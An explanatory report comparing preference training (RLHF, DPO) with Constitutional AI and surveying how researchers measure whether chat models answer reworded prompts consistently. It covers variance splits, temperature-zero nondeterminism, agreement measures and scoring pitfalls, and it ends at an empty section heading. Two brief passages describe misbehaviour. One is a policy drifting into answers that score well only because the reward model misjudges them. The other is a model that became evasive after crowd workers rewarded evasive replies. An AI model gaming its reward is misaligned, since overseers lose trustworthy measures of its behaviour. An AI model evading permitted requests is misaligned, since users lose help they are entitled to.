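# Consistency of aligned language models across paraphrased prompts, and whether self-critique training makes answers more stable than preference training

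## Paraphrased prompts and the two ways of training a chat model

A chat model is a language model trained to answer people's messages. Its answer to a question may change when only the wording changes. Two well-known methods for shaping a model's answers are preference training, which teaches the model from people's choices between answers, and Constitutional AI, which has the model criticise and rewrite its own answers against written principles. No published experiment appears to compare how consistently models trained by each method answer reworded prompts, with everything else held equal.

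Take four ways of asking about a common painkiller:

- Is it safe to take ibuprofen after a glass of wine?
- After a glass of wine, is it safe to take ibuprofen?
- Is it dangerous to take ibuprofen after a glass of wine?
- My friend says ibuprofen after a glass of wine is fine. She's right, isn't she?

Suppose a model answers yes when a question about ibuprofen and wine opens with "Is it safe", but gives a warning when the question opens with the wine. Neither answer is reliable information about ibuprofen, because the answer depends on word order. Each user sees only one answer, so they can't notice the inconsistency.

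Evaluators have the same problem on a larger scale. If a benchmark words each question only one way, the score partly reflects how the model handles those particular wordings, and two models might swap ranks if the questions were reworded. Developers worry about coverage, because checking that a model declines a dangerous request tests only one wording, and users will send others, sometimes on purpose.

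People's answers also change when questions are reworded. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) cites a considerable literature on surveys in which minute differences in a question's wording substantially change how respondents answer. This matters both as a comparison with models and because preference training uses people's answers to worded questions as data.

### Prompts, requests and rewordings

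A *prompt* is the exact text that the model receives. A *request* is what the sender wants, which takes some inference to work out. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It asks them to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally", and notes that someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several words.

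A *paraphrase* rewords a request without changing its meaning. The two questions above that ask whether the combination is "safe" are paraphrases of each other. A *framing change* also alters emphasis, point of view or polarity, so a different answer may be justified. Asking whether the combination is "dangerous" reverses the polarity. A "no" to that question agrees with a "yes" to the question about safety, so a researcher who only counted yeses would record a contradiction that does not exist. The version with the friend invites agreement, and a good answer might address the friend's claim.

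The boundary between a paraphrase and a new request is not sharp. "I've just had a glass of wine, can I take ibuprofen?" turns a general question into a personal one. It would be sensible to ask about stomach ulcers in response, but slightly odd if the question were general. Changing the facts, say from one glass to two bottles, makes a new request. Researchers have to decide where to draw the line, and their results depend on that choice.

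One more source of variation has nothing to do with wording. A language model produces text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a raw score $z_i$ to each candidate token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The number $T$ is the *sampling temperature*. If there are only two possible tokens and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring token has a probability of about 73% at $T=1$ and 88% at $T=0.5$. As $T$ approaches zero, that probability approaches 100%. At ordinary temperatures, the same prompt can produce different answers on different tries, so any measure of the effect of wording has to account for this variation.

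### Preference training

*Pretraining* adjusts a network's parameters to predict each token in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer questions well. Developers improve its answers through *supervised fine-tuning*, in which people write good answers to sample prompts and developers train the model to make those answers more probable.

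Most later work follows the recipe OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors as labellers. They used about 13,000 prompts in a supervised stage, followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which labellers judge answers the model has written. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attribute the switch to two factors. Comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one, and qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have a single correct text.

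The InstructGPT labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The researchers used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train a *reward model*, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Its link to the labellers' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

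$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer that the labeller preferred, $y_l$ the answer that lost, and $r(x,y)$ the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The left side is the probability that a labeller prefers $y_w$. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives about 73%. Training chooses the reward model's parameters $\phi$ so as to minimise

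$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of comparisons and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over it. The loss falls as the winning answers pull ahead of the losing ones.

This formula uses only the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt does not change the loss. The comparisons therefore do not set a common scale across prompts, including across two wordings of the same request, which count as separate prompts.

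A comparison also does not show why one answer was preferred. Liu and colleagues give a real pair of answers to a question about who the South African president is. One answer is just "Jacob Zuma". The preferred answer names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions change, and recommends checking a recent source. The label does not show whether this answer was preferred for the correct name or for its caution.

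In the last stage, reinforcement learning raises the chat model's expected score while a penalty holds it near its starting point:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_x}\Big[\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The chat model, or *policy*, is $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. $\mathcal{D}_x$ is a collection of prompts, which in this stage need no human labels; InstructGPT used about 31,000. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid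 x)\big)$ over answers drawn from $\pi_\theta$. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of parting. Without the penalty, the policy can drift into answers that score well only because the reward model misjudges them. (The main InstructGPT models also had a term that rewarded continued good prediction of ordinary text.)

This objective has an exact solution, which shows what $\beta$ does:

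$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their scores differ by 1, the solution makes the higher-scoring answer about 2.7 times as likely as the other when $\beta=1$, and about 22,000 times as likely when $\beta=0.1$. Real training only approximates this solution.

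Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the same formula. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved it for the reward, which gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. In the difference between two answers to one prompt the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels, so the policy itself can stand in for the reward model. Let $s_\theta(x,y)$ be the score that the policy implies for an answer:

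$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The loss on a single comparison is then the reward model's loss with $s_\theta$ in place of $r_\phi$, and training minimises its average over $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

Unlike RLHF, DPO uses no separate reward model or reinforcement-learning loop. It learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so it doesn't need sampling during training either. Both methods can use exactly the same human judgments, and *preference training* here refers to both RLHF and DPO.

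### One prompt through both pipelines

Anthropic introduced the alternative, self-critique training, in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The paper illustrates it with a user who asks, "Can you help me hack into my neighbor's wifi?" The same prompt can also illustrate RLHF.

A model fresh from supervised fine-tuning might produce four answers to the wifi prompt: directions for a hacking app, a flat refusal, a refusal that mentions privacy and the law, and a suggestion to ask the neighbour for the password. A labeller ranks them, and the six resulting pairwise comparisons go into the reward model's training set. Which answer ranks first depends a good deal on the labeller's instructions. Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. On an earlier Anthropic project, crowd workers rewarded evasive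 replies to harmful requests, and the resulting model became evasive. During reinforcement learning, the policy writes a new answer to the prompt, the reward model scores it without any person reading it, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable.

Constitutional AI begins with an assistant that RLHF has trained only to be helpful. In the published example, a user asks for help breaking into someone's wifi, and the assistant recommends a fictional app. The researchers' software then adds an instruction to identify ways in which the answer is harmful, unethical or illegal, and the model writes a critique saying that breaking in invades the person's privacy and may be against the law. Next, the software adds an instruction to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The revised answer advises against breaking in and mentions possible legal trouble.

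Each pair of instructions, one for the critique and one for the revision, is called a *principle*. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles, many of them quite similar, and drew one at random at every step. They ran four rounds of critique and revision on each of 182,831 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. People wrote 42,496 of these prompts, and a language model generated the rest. They did all sampling at temperature 1.

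Fine-tuning then trains a pretrained model on the original prompts and the revised answers, without the critiques. The finished model answers the wifi question in one pass, without critiquing itself first, so "self-critique" refers only to how the training data was made. The critiques may not even be necessary, since asking large models directly for a revision worked about as well. To preserve helpfulness, the researchers also included answers that the RLHF assistant had given to 135,296 ordinary prompts.

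The second stage of Constitutional AI is preference training in which a language model judges some of the comparisons. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to the wifi prompt. Another language model, usually a pretrained one, receives them as options A and B, along with a principle from a second set of 16. One of these principles favours what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probability that the judging model gives to each option becomes the label. The researchers combined 182,831 of these AI-judged comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model (Anthropic's term is "preference model") on the mixture, and ran reinforcement learning as in RLHF.

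An AI judge can thus supply a graded label, while a single human choice records only a win or loss. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, a label of 0.6 corresponds to a score gap of about 0.4, and a label of 0.99 to a gap of about 4.6. When the judge reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues limited them to between 0.4 and 0.6 because models trained without this limit gave more extreme answers.

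The prompt could be reworded as "Will you help me hack the wifi next door?" If both wordings are in the training data, neither pipeline marks them as the same request. Under RLHF, each wording gets its own candidate answers and perhaps a different labeller. Under Constitutional AI, each gets its own sampled answer and its own randomly chosen principles. Ouyang and colleagues removed near-duplicate prompts, but they identified these by a long shared opening, so many paraphrases would remain. Any consistency across wordings therefore has to come from how the model generalises.

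### Three differences in one comparison

"Self-critique versus preference" sounds like a single contrast. Laid out stage by stage, the two systems differ in three ways at once.

| Training stage | Who judges or edits | Where the principles are | What the model learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, supervised | People | Instructions to labellers | Answers written by people |
| InstructGPT, reinforcement learning | People | Instructions to labellers | Comparisons |
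| Constitutional AI, revision | Language model | 16 written principles | Rewritten answers |
| Constitutional AI, harmlessness | Language model | 16 written principles | Comparisons |
| Constitutional AI, helpfulness | People | Instructions to crowd workers | Comparisons |

People usually distinguish the two training methods by who does the judging. Coyne distinguishes human annotators who extend the designers' own views to new cases, those who supply independent evidence, and those who have some authority to decide how the system should behave. A language model that applies a company's principles seems closest to the first group. But either a model or a person could judge with or without principles.

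Both training methods put principles in writing, but to different degrees. The InstructGPT labellers had detailed written instructions, an onboarding process and a shared chat room for questions. In Constitutional AI, the model is given a principle each time it produces a critique or a comparison, and outsiders can read the whole list. Bai and colleagues chose the word "constitutional" partly to emphasize that every developer picks some principles, even if they stay hidden or implicit. They argue that outsiders can learn little about the aims of training from tens of thousands of private labels.

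*Whether the model learns from rewritten answers or from comparisons* is independent of both. A model trained on rewritten answers learns to imitate complete texts, while a comparison only moves it from one text towards another. A developer could turn rewritten answers into comparisons by treating each revision as preferred over its original and running DPO on the pairs. People could also do the rewriting.

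If a model trained with Constitutional AI gave steadier answers to paraphrases than a model trained with RLHF, the cause could be the judge, the written principles, the rewritten answers, or some mixture of them. Comparing the 2022 systems would not separate these explanations. All their reinforcement-learning runs used the same set of training prompts, but the RLHF runs started from a pretrained model, while the constitutional runs started from one already fine-tuned on revisions. The assistant that wrote the critiques had also been trained with RLHF. A clean test would keep the starting model and the prompts fixed and change one of the three factors at a time.

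### How the methods mix in 2026

The methods have since moved closer at Anthropic, where rewritten answers and AI comparisons now both draw on the same document. The company's old constitution was a list of standalone principles, while the January 2026 version explains at length the reasons behind the behaviour it describes. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, the company uses this text at several stages of training. Claude uses it to generate documents and conversations about the constitution, answers in line with it, and rankings of possible answers.

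*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training on synthetic documents about the constitution, supervised fine-tuning on high-quality answers to difficult questions, and reinforcement learning in varied environments. One of its data sets clearly derives from the 2022 revision stage. Claude drafts an answer, then reviews the whole conversation beside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrites the answer to fit that section. Anthropic also still uses preference training. The paper mentions the company's preference model for RLHF and reports that the vast majority of the data used to train Claude 4 for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour was standard chat-based RLHF data.

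Anthropic still uses human judges as well. The system card it published in September 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives the values in the constitution as the aim of post-training and lists "preference selection" among its crowd workers' tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences in how the November card for version 5.2 describes training. A current Claude model is therefore a poor example of self-critique training alone, and tests comparing it with another company's model compare two mixtures of training methods.

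In the constitution, Askell and colleagues want Claude's character and values to stay "fundamentally stable" from creative writing to technical work, while its tone adapts to the setting. This aim concerns character more than the wording of individual answers. They also generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, and accept that judgment comes "at some expense of predictability".

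## How to measure variation between answers to the same request

In the basic experiment, researchers write several paraphrases of a request, send each one to the model several times, and record the decision in every answer, such as yes or no. Repeating the same paraphrase shows how much the answers vary by chance alone.

*AlienBench* (2026), a benchmark that asks models to describe creatures from other planets, used this design with a baseline prompt, five rewordings and ten responses per wording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) covered more requests, rewording 262 prompts and sampling each paraphrase four times. One prompt describes a dog in a waterproof coat and an unframed watercolour, both out in the rain, and asks which to move under cover first. The researchers found no statistically reliable shift in the choices of four models.

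### Splitting the variance

Suppose a researcher sends five wordings of the ibuprofen question to a model, ten times each, and gets these results:

| Wording | Share of "yes" | Variance within the wording | Squared distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it safe to take ibuprofen after a glass of wine? | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| After a glass of wine, is it safe to take ibuprofen? | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
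| Is taking ibuprofen after a glass of wine safe? | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Is ibuprofen safe to take after a glass of wine? | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Can you safely take ibuprofen after a glass of wine? | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.102 | 0.108 |

If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, a set of answers with a yes share of $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$. The 50 answers together have a yes share of 0.7, so their total variance is 0.21. This splits exactly into two parts:

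$$\bar p(1-\bar p) \;=\; \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i(1-p_i) \;+\; \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}(p_i-\bar p)^2$$

Here $k$ is the number of wordings, $p_i$ is the yes share for wording $i$, and $\bar p$ is the mean of those shares. The first sum gives a *within-prompt variance* of 0.102, which measures the variation among answers to the same prompt. The second gives a *between-paraphrase variance* of 0.108, which measures the variation among the average answers to different wordings. Wording therefore accounts for about half of the total variance. Most of the between-paraphrase variance comes from the "Can you safely" version. Without that version it would be 0.0225, so the result depends heavily on which paraphrases the researcher writes.

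Part of the between-paraphrase variance of 0.108 could be sampling noise. Ten answers give only a rough estimate of how often a model says yes to a wording, so the five estimates would differ a little even if the wording had no effect. The sampling variance of each share is about 0.102/9, or 0.011, so noise could account for roughly 0.011 of the 0.108. (Strictly, it is four-fifths of that, because the mean is calculated from the same five shares.) A simple check is to shuffle the 50 answers among the five wordings many times and count how often the between-paraphrase variance is at least 0.108. Here that would happen in fewer than one shuffle in 10,000. With only one answer per wording, no calculation can separate variation between wordings from variation between repeated answers to the same wording.

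For a fixed number of model calls, extra wordings usually reduce error more than extra samples. If we treat the five wordings as a random sample of all the ways to ask the question, the usual small-sample corrections give a variance of about 0.124 among wordings and about 0.113 within a wording. With $k$ wordings and $n$ samples of each, the mean yes share has an error variance of $0.124/k + 0.113/(kn)$. Five wordings with ten samples each give a standard error of 0.16, while ten wordings with five samples each give 0.12 for the same 50 calls.

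*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) calls the two parts of this split paraphrase uncertainty and sampling uncertainty, and measures sensitivity as the fraction of total uncertainty that comes from paraphrasing. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026), which studies models that score answers, divides the variance of scores across reworded versions by the variance across exact repeats. Scores for reworded versions also include the random variation seen in exact repeats, so a ratio near one means that wording had little effect.

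The split between variance from prompts and variance from sampling can also differ greatly between two properties of the same texts. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), the choice of prompt explained 36% of the variance in how original the answers were, and sampling explained 11%. For the number of ideas in the answers, the choice of prompt explained 4% and sampling explained 34%. The prompts were different requests rather than paraphrases, so these percentages do not carry over to rewording, but they are a reason not to treat variance as one property of a model.

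Anyone comparing models also has to check whether the differences between them are larger than this noise. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) put ten questions about values to 12 models. For each model and question, they added the standard deviation over repeats to the standard deviation over 30 versions of the instructions, then divided the sum by the standard deviation between models. The result exceeded one for 49 of 117 usable model-question pairs. Some versions changed the framing, for example by using a friendly or combative tone, and adding standard deviations overstates the combined noise. Still, a single wording would be a poor basis for ranking those models.

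### Why temperature zero still needs a retest baseline

Setting the temperature to zero should remove the randomness of sampling, so many researchers do this and run each prompt only once. For example, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) chose this setting in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* so that changes in answers would come from the prompt.

The same prompt can produce different answers even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes an experiment that sent one large open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

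The texts differed because the server was busier at some times than at others. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch affects the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Because computers round, a different order gives slightly different sums, and if two tokens have almost equal scores, that is enough to change which one scores higher. When the researchers replaced the relevant routines with ones that add in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

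Queens is in New York City, so these 80 texts may make fewer than 80 different claims. But other differences between answers can change test results. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same tests changed by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero.

Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, compared exact repeats of prompts with small rewordings at temperature zero. For OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the number of distinct texts divided by the number of runs was 0.24 with exact repeats and 0.57 with rewordings. For a small Llama model, the figures were 0.09 and 0.27. Rewording clearly added variation, but exact repeats also varied, so the 0.57 alone would overstate the effect of rewording. The study is small and counts any change of words, so it provides little evidence about changed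 decisions.

Some models do not offer temperature zero. According to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning models reject requests that set the temperature, while DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts the setting but ignores it.

Even if temperature zero made a model perfectly repeatable, it would hide how likely each answer was, because the model would always give the most likely one. If the yes shares in the ibuprofen example reflect the model's underlying probabilities for a one-word answer, they would become 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0 at temperature zero. Within-prompt variance would fall to zero, but between-paraphrase variance would rise from 0.108 to 0.16. A wording with a 60% chance of a yes would give the same result as one with a 100% chance. *GYROval* (2026) repeats this warning from Miller, with a true/false example in which moving to temperature zero triples the variance from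 1/12 to 1/4.

Researchers therefore need a *retest baseline*, the rate at which the decision changes when they repeat the identical prompt. They have to measure it with the same software, settings and scoring they use for the paraphrases. Nguyen and Ahmad measured no variation between repeats for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but they treat that zero as a lower bound because they had limited control over randomness in models they accessed through a company's servers.

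### The measures in use

Researchers summarise variation in many ways, and the same 50 answers can look fairly steady or quite erratic.

| Measure | Calculation | Ibuprofen example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency rate | Share of answers that match the most common answer | 0.70 |
| Pairwise agreement | Chance that answers to two different wordings match | 0.53 |
| Flip rate | Share of answers to the other wordings that differ from the majority answer to the original | 0.375 |
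| Best-to-worst spread | Highest yes share minus lowest | 0.90 |
| Standard deviation | Square root of the between-paraphrase variance | 0.33 |
| Entropy | Unpredictability of the answer, in bits | 0.88 |

Kamal and colleagues use the *consistency rate*. If the answer must be yes or no, this rate cannot fall below 0.5, so 0.7 is worse than it sounds. Consistency averaged 0.913 when they paraphrased the instruction but 0.407 when they reordered the answer options, so different kinds of change need separate figures. Reordering options tests whether a model favours certain positions in a list, which has little to do with how it reads a sentence.

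*Pairwise agreement* does not need a reference answer. In the example, two answers to different wordings match 53% of the time, compared with 77% for two answers to the same wording. PromptSensiScore, the measure used in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026), also compares pairs, averaging the difference in correctness between every two wordings of a question.

The *flip rate* is easy to understand, but it depends on which wording counts as the original, even when the model hasn't changed. In the table, the original is the wording that always got a yes, so its retest baseline is zero and the flip rate of 0.375 is all excess. If the original were the wording with a yes share of 0.6, the flip rate would be 0.275, which is lower than that wording's retest baseline of 0.4. With the "Can you safely" version as the original, the flip rate would be 0.85.

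Some researchers count a question as flipped if *any* of its paraphrases changes the answer. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), a study of models that answer questions about chest X-rays, defines its flip rate this way. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) reports an ordinary flip rate and a "worst-case instability", which records whether any rewording changes a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse. Worst cases matter in medicine, but rates that count any flip rise with the number of paraphrases. If each paraphrase independently had a 10% chance of changing the answer, a question with five paraphrases would flip 41% of the time, compared with 10% for a question with one. The *best-to-worst spread* also tends to grow as researchers add wordings, so it is comparable only between studies that use the same number.

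The *standard deviation of accuracy* comes in two versions that are easy to confuse. One takes a model's accuracy on a whole test under each wording and measures how much those accuracies differ. Changes on individual questions can then cancel out, as when a rewording fixes ten answers and spoils ten others. The other version calculates a standard deviation for each question first and then averages over questions, so nothing cancels. Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, takes this approach with three wordings per question, and asks each with eight different orders of the answer options:

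$$\mathrm{XParaCon} = -\log_2\!\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{SD}_i\Big)$$

$N$ is the number of questions, and $\mathrm{SD}_i$ is the standard deviation of the model's accuracy over the three wordings of question $i$. Each extra point means half as much variation. On mathematics questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.924, which corresponds to an average standard deviation of 0.26, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 5.164, or 0.028. This comparison is unfair to the Llama model, because Choi kept only questions on which that same model had been inconsistent. XParaCon also gives full marks for being wrong in a steady way. Mistral-7B scored 2.728 on these questions with only 34% accuracy, better than the Llama model with 74%. (Choi also uses the measure to evaluate fine-tuning for consistency.)

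To compare longer answers, researchers need a way to decide whether two texts mean the same thing, and a common one is *embedding similarity*. A separate model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the researcher calculates how closely the two embeddings point in the same direction. This works for topic and style but often fails on negation. Alkaeed and colleagues note that "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" can get a high similarity score. An answer that calls a drug safe could also score close to one that calls it unsafe.

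*Entropy over meanings* avoids this if the grouping is right. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models*, had a language model judge whether pairs of answers were equivalent, sorted the answers into groups with the same meaning, and calculated

$$H = -\sum_{m} q_m\log_2 q_m$$

where $q_m$ is the share of answers in group $m$. The result is zero bits if all answers agree and one bit if they split evenly between two meanings. In the ibuprofen example it is 0.88 bits. When the wording is held fixed, the average is 0.48 bits, so wording accounts for a little under half of the entropy. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) reports 1.01 bits for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for GPT-4 over ten paraphrases of each question. Those researchers took one answer per paraphrase, so there is no retest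 baseline to compare with.

### Agreement that chance would produce anyway

Suppose a model answers 100 different yes/no questions in two wordings each, and its two answers match on 90 of them. If it says yes half the time in each wording, this is good evidence of stability, because unrelated answers would match on only about 50 questions. If it says yes 90% of the time in each wording, the evidence is weaker, because unrelated answers would both be yes on about 81 questions and both be no on about 1, which makes 82 matches by chance.

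*Cohen's kappa*, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. With an even split of answers, kappa is $(0.90-0.50)/0.50 = 0.80$. With 90% yeses, it is $(0.90-0.82)/0.18 = 0.44$.

This matters when comparing training methods, because training may change how often a model says yes or refuses. If one answer became more common, raw agreement would rise even if the model were as sensitive to wording as before. When nearly all answers are the same, however, a few disagreements can change kappa a lot, and if every answer is yes, kappa is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero. It is best to report kappa with raw agreement and the share of each answer.

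### Paraphrases that change the meaning

Researchers usually have a language model write the paraphrases, and many are faulty. Human reviewers accepted 33% to 92% of the paraphrases in *Say It Another Way* (2025), depending on the kind of rewording and the model that wrote them.

Some faults in paraphrases are subtle. One question in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) was which two terms describe weather, and one option was "wind direction and amount of erosion". The paraphrase changed this option to "how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows". Both annotators objected that the question required two terms and the new option was no longer a pair of terms.

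Alkaeed and colleagues checked ten rewordings of each of 200 medical questions in several stages. At least two of three language-inference models had to find that the original and the rewording implied each other. Two language models and a clinician then reviewed the remaining rewordings, which left 1,761 of the initial 2,000. Sadanandan and Behzadan applied a useful rule for yes/no questions. They had a language model keep a paraphrase only if it would have the same correct answer as the original for every possible X-ray. This removed 93.3% of the paraphrases that used negation.

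Even a careful filter leaves doubtful cases. Sadanandan and Behzadan count "Is there X?" and "Can X be identified?" as equivalent, yet a condition may be present without being identifiable on the image. Rewordings of this type had the highest flip rates in their study, 25–35%, compared with 6–8% for replacing a word with a synonym. Some of the extra flips might be reasonable responses to a slightly different question. But a very strict filter tends to keep rewordings close to the original, which probably cause fewer flips than what real users write.

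### Changes of format and unreliable scoring

A scoring program that looks for an exact string can count a change in format as a change in answer. If a model answers "B" to one wording and "The answer is B, because..." to another, the program records two different answers. Kamal and colleagues avoided a simple case of this by translating labels back before scoring, so that "1" and "A" counted as the same option.

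Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, built the ParaConsist benchmark of 150 requests with five variants each and tested five compact models on it at temperature zero. When a request called for a bare label or a single choice, the models often switched to conversational prose on its variants. Only about 22% of the answers contained the correct label as a whole word, and about 78% were outside the set of allowed answers.

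Searching for the label inside a longer text would not have recovered most of the answers, so the change was more than added politeness around the right label. It is harder to tell whether the judgment also changed, since an answer without a label may still express the same one. Liu and Meng's overall score combines agreement between answers, embedding similarity and stability of length. These three parts are more informative than the total, because a drop in the total could mean that a model reached a different conclusion or only that it wrote more.

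In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury separated a model's decision from the format of its reply more cleanly. They asked eight open models to sort 4,000 short news texts into four categories and reply in JSON, a format with named fields that other programs can read. Each model received a base prompt and three paraphrases, each run three times. The researchers extracted the category even from replies with broken JSON.

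In 20 of 21 comparisons across seven of the models, the paraphrase and the base prompt produced the same category more than 90% of the time. The format was far less stable. Qwen2.5-7B produced usable JSON in 98.6% of replies to the base prompt, but in only 31% of replies to two of the paraphrases. In one example, it chose "Sports" both times but left out the brackets around a list. Sampling noise can't explain this drop, because the model produced usable JSON for 98.4% of the news texts in all three runs of the base prompt. A researcher who scored only valid JSON would wrongly conclude that rewording had made the model much worse at classifying news.

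The eighth model, Olmo-3-7B, was unsteady in both respects, with categories matching only 20–35% of the time. Yet it had the highest stability, 94.5%, on one measure, which was whether a reply met the full list of format requirements in all three runs or in none. It scored high because its replies usually missed the requirements in every run, and only 12% of its replies to the base prompt met them.

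Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Flaw or Artifact?* that rigid scoring exaggerates sensitivity to prompt wording. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, when a program compared the probabilities of the answer options, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When a language model compared the full answers with the correct one, the standard deviation was 0.005.

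That 0.005 is a standard deviation for the whole test, so changes on individual questions could cancel out, and some did. When people graded Gemma-2's answers to 50 of the ARC-Challenge questions, the model was either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12 on 86% of them. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was only 52%. On the other 48%, whether the model was right depended on the template, which might not bother a developer who wants a reliable benchmark score but would matter to a user with one question.

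Output format explains only part of the variation between prompts. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) studied models that rate whether images and text are unsafe, using several groups of prompts, each requiring a particular output format. Differences among paraphrases within the same format accounted for 87% of the variance across prompts.

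Replacing string matching with an automatic judge, a language model that scores the answers, adds another source of error. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), researchers asked two models to choose the better of two responses, using two equivalent wordings of the judging instructions. One judge's majority choice was the same under both wordings for eight of ten questions, and the other's was the same for seven of ten. Hua and colleagues found much closer agreement between their judge and people, probably because checking an answer against a known correct one is easier than picking the better of two.

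Even a fairly accurate judge creates flips. If it misreads 5% of yes/no answers at random, two answers with the same meaning will appear to disagree about 9.5% of the time. If the same judge also reads the repeats for the retest baseline, the baseline will include most of this error, which is another reason to have a baseline.

Researchers need to decide in advance how to treat refusals and vague answers. Sadanandan and Behzadan excluded between 3.2% and 8.7% of responses, including refusals and answers of "possibly", because their program could not classify them. If a rewording turns a yes into a "possibly", dropping that answer hides a real change. Nguyen and Ahmad marked a model's variance on a question as undefined when refusals left fewer than two valid answers, because otherwise constant refusal would have looked like perfectly stable opinions. There are separate measures for how consistently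 a model refuses.

### Stability that has nothing to do with the question

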